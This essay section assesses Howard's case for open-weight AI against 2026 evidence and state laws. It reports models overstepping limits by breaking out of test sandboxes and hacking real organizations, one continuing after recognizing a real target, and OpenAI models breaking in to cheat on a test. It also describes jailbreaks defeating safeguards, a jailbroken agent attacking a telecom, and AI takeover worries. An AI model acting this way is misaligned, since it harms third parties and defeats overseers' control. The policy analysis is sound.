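In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*). OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on July 8, and Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

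Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and continued its attack after recognizing that the system was real. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. A research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release also broke into a company's application, but stopped when it realized that the target was real.

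British government researchers found similar behavior in tests where they deliberately gave models internet access. The models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The known damage was also far from catastrophic. Howard could fairly say that the models were in use, because people had given them tools and told them to attack something. But developers have to test models to find out what they can do. If testing counts as use, Howard's proposal to regulate use would also regulate part of development.

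The incidents also show a weakness in relying on liability. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, and nobody can sue over an attack they don't know about. They found out because Anthropic chose to look and then told them.

These were the kind of dangerous-capability tests that the white paper recommends, which is also a problem for its supporters. Anderljung and colleagues do say that such tests should be safe to perform, for example in isolated environments. But a law that required more testing without setting standards for isolation could cause more accidents.

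### From SB 1047 to the state laws

Howard, by then running the research lab Answer.AI, applied his argument to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large models. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a personal submission to the bill's authors, Howard (2024) objected to its broad definition of a covered model, its shutdown and reporting requirements, and its penalties and fees. He argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make them. He asked legislators to regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and to build expertise inside government.

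Accountable AI's *SB 1047* notes that critics of the bill often ignored its $100 million threshold, which would have excluded most small developers. It treats the possible effect on open frontier models as a more serious concern, because those models help limit the power of a few large labs. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June, Howard (2024) again urged legislators to regulate systems instead of models. He later added that, according to the California legislature's privacy committee, the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was originally meant to cover systems.

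Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *A victory for innovation and open source*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, celebrated the veto and called regulating technology rather than applications a fundamental mistake.

The state laws that followed do regulate developers, but mostly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect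 on January 1, 2027.

None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training a model, and as of December 2026 no major jurisdiction appears to do so. New York has opened a register for large developers, but it isn't a licensing system. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers but doesn't require approval before training. China comes closest. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion, but they exempt development that isn't offered to the public. The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to finished models and didn't cover training. After the summer's accidents, lawmakers from both American parties called for new scrutiny and regulation of the industry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

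## The claim that open models make society safer

If powerful models will spread whatever governments do, people need a way to defend themselves against those who misuse them. Howard would give everyone full access. He accepts that some people would use open models to hurt or rob others, but he says most would use them to create and protect. Experts in computer security, biological weapons and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) could study the best models, and anyone could use what they learned. Howard thinks these experts would identify and counter threats better than a handful of people at a for-profit company.

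Howard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own work in a similar way. Their executives warn about AI's dangers but build it anyway, because they believe nobody can properly understand the risks without access to the best models. This is a fair point, but it supports access for serious researchers more than access for everyone.

Howard also worries that if most of society relied on a few closed models, one flaw could affect everyone who used them, and outsiders couldn't inspect the models to find it. He quotes a submission to the US government in which researchers at Stanford and Princeton warned of "single points of failure in complex systems". But open weights don't guarantee that people will use different models. If thousands of companies build on the same downloaded model, their products all share its flaws, and each company has to update its own copy.

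### The comparison with open-source software

Howard's main evidence comes from open-source software. Nearly every website uses an open-source web server such as Apache, usually running on Linux, an open-source operating system. Skeptics once thought such projects were crazy. Howard also dislikes the white paper's word "proliferation", which makes people think of nuclear weapons. He says people usually call copying software "installing" or "sharing".

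This history is good evidence that people can build something very valuable by sharing their work. Howard also draws a lesson about safety from it. Computer security experts distrust "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, its maintainers can publish a fix for users to install.

A model's weights are harder to fix than source code, which programmers can read line by line. Nobody can read billions of numbers and see everything a model might do. A developer can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers need control over access to monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model, and that they permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Developers can still train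 a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

Howard could reply that defenders don't need to fix the model, because they can use it to find and fix flaws in everything else. That depends on whether they can do so before attackers exploit those flaws. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of this on the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, identified the flaws from the published fixes and built web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them. This worked on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26.

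Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. So even in open-source software, a few days of secrecy can help defenders.

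### The Enlightenment and the atom bomb

Howard also compares open AI models to the spread of education and the vote. Opponents of the Enlightenment assumed ordinary people couldn't handle freedom. He quotes the philosopher Joseph de Maistre, who wrote that "Man in general, if reduced to himself, is too wicked to be free", and says history has proved that view wrong. He adds that sociologists have documented "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and must be controlled. For example, he cites the writer Rebecca Solnit's account of how the 1985 Mexico City earthquake turned the public against one-party rule and revived civil society.

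These examples are a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people say that others can't be trusted with power. But Anderljung and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on de Maistre's view of human nature. Someone can believe that almost everyone is decent and still worry about a tool that lets one person kill thousands. Everyone else can outvote a malicious voter, but their good intentions don't reduce the damage a pandemic does.

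*How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a webinar in the summer of 2023 where Howard faced a version of this objection. He and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face discussed the white paper with Anderljung and O'Keefe. O'Keefe recalls that they asked Howard whether he would still favor open release if an AI system turned out to be more like an atom bomb than voting. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe, who also starts from a presumption in favor of open source, thinks that is a fine position, but that it leaves no policy for the case where Howard is wrong.

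Howard asks his readers to imagine the most powerful technology in history, which would very likely have some uses resembling a bomb. His essay suggests one answer to this danger, that bad people would get such a model anyway and everyone else would need it for protection. That works only if having the model protects people, and not every powerful technology does, since giving every citizen an atom bomb wouldn't stop anyone else's from going off.

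### Marginal risk

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had brought large benefits, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could be too dangerous to release that way, at least initially. They suggested getting some of the same benefits in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access.

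In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examined the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other tools. To measure it, a researcher has to describe a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how well existing defenses work against it, and show what the open model changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was insufficient to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

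This test is useful because an open model adds little danger if it only tells people what they could find in a library. But the result depends on what researchers compare the model with. If they compare each new open model with the previous one, every release may add only a little risk, even if the total becomes large.

### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Much of the technology industry now makes Howard's argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24 that also defends distillation, argues mainly for open weights and had more than 270 signatories by August 3. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they mostly offer closed models. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software and warn that a few closed models would create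 single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Some signatories sell the chips and cloud computing used to run open models.

Anthropic didn't sign. Three days later, Amodei wrote in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disagrees with the letter's claim about defenders, and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers.

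Amodei's proposal might restrict open models more than it first appears to. A mandatory test has little effect unless a model can fail it, and failing would presumably delay or prevent release. For the most capable open models, such a test would be close to the deployment license in the white paper. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) suggests the narrower approach of evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. Howard's objection to guarantees applies here too, since anyone with the weights could restore a missing capability by fine-tuning.

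### Cyberattacks and cyberdefense

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave defenders of this claim a good example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send any stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

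The attacker was a closed company's system. OpenAI says its models broke in to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open source was the fastest way to give defenders, "not just the biggest companies", what they need. His company's business depends on open models, but its experience is strong evidence that some defenders need them. Hugging Face also said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Providers could give verified defenders a less restricted service, though a company under attack might not have time to apply.

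Restricted access has helped defenders too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave them a head start on attackers, which is harder to arrange when everyone gets a model on the same day. The advantage lasts only until open models catch up, which Barry estimates takes six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

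Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say GLM-5.3 ended that head start. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They think the model significantly increases what malicious people can do, but can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but AISI, a government body, similarly reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

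Z.ai evidently saw some danger too. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Criminals are already using these models. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek Flash that attacked a telecom company and 13 organizations hosted on its systems. The attacker mostly left the agent alone, occasionally sending messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. It's unclear whether the attacker had downloaded the weights or was using a hosted service. The attacker relied on a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which would have been less necessary if they had retrained the model to stop refusing.

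Closed models have helped criminals too. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The availability of closed models to criminals reduces the marginal risk of open models but doesn't eliminate it. A company can detect and ban a customer who misuses its service, while open models give attackers "more options outside of monitored services", according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

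The telecom attack also supports Howard's advice to protect the targets. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then exploited others that had been public since 2013 and 2020. It also reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still had its default password. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models away from bad actors could divert money and attention from this kind of basic security.

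Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He reconsidered after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but is "nervous about it", and isn't sure "fine" is the right word for an expensive period of repairs. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

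Open models have clearly made some attacks cheaper and easier, but the evidence doesn't show that attackers have gained more than defenders. The balance is hard to measure, partly because prevented attacks are less likely to make the news than successful ones. Ament and colleagues make no claim about it. So far, the damage looks more like a costly problem than a collapse of the internet, which fits Howard's expectations better than those of the people who feared a disaster.

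### Biology

Howard's argument is weaker in biology, because defenders can't protect people from a virus as quickly as they can patch software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. Giving more scientists access to the same model might speed up their research, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute what they designed.

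There is much less evidence about how open models affect the risk of biological attacks in practice. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it tested for comparison. This is weak evidence of whether the answers would help someone cause harm. Attackers would also have to do difficult practical work, and most past attempts by people outside governments have killed nobody. But a defense that works almost every time may not be enough against a pandemic, so Howard's favorable evidence from software doesn't settle the question.

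### Whether there is time to wait

Howard advises governments not to rush. He quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who say fears about new technologies rise, peak and fade, as they did with the printing press and the phonograph. He thinks society will learn more with time, and writes that "we have time" because AI would have to surpass the combined abilities of human society.

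For support, he cites a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. They meant AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of many separate conditions, a method that can produce far too low an estimate if each probability is slightly too low.

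By December 2026, that estimate looked much too confident. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). AI was also speeding up AI research. But AI still had clear weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models and found that none met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task.

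Forecasters disagree widely about the future of AI. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates are after 2043, and the milestone excludes physical work, but the forecasts are still hard to reconcile with a chance below 1% by 2043. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is far more worried. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

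The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, gives a different reason to wait in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026. He is neutral on banning open-weight models and doubts they can last. He expects governments to ignore warnings about misuse and then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, to the first serious disaster. He thinks AI will probably make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, so governments would have time to act. In his view, campaigning for a ban now would use up political influence and probably fail.

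Alexander thinks takeover is different, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and by the first attack it would be too late to respond. He doesn't see this as a strong reason to ban open models today, because closed models are ahead of them. If companies learn to make their own models safe, those models could help prepare for dangerous open ones. He also shares Howard's concern about power, and thinks open weights could help people stay independent of large AI companies.

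Howard's argument about misuse depends on the first disaster being small. He admits that AI might improve so quickly that no minor biological attack happens before a catastrophic one becomes possible. A ban after a disaster wouldn't remove the models people had already downloaded. Releasing a dangerous model therefore removes some of the options Howard wants society to keep, just as a bad law might.

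Alexander's prediction gives Howard his own reason to worry, because a government that waits for a disaster may write its rules in a panic, and such rules are the most likely to give control to a few companies and officials. If Alexander is right, adopting modest rules earlier might protect open models better than having no rules until something goes wrong.
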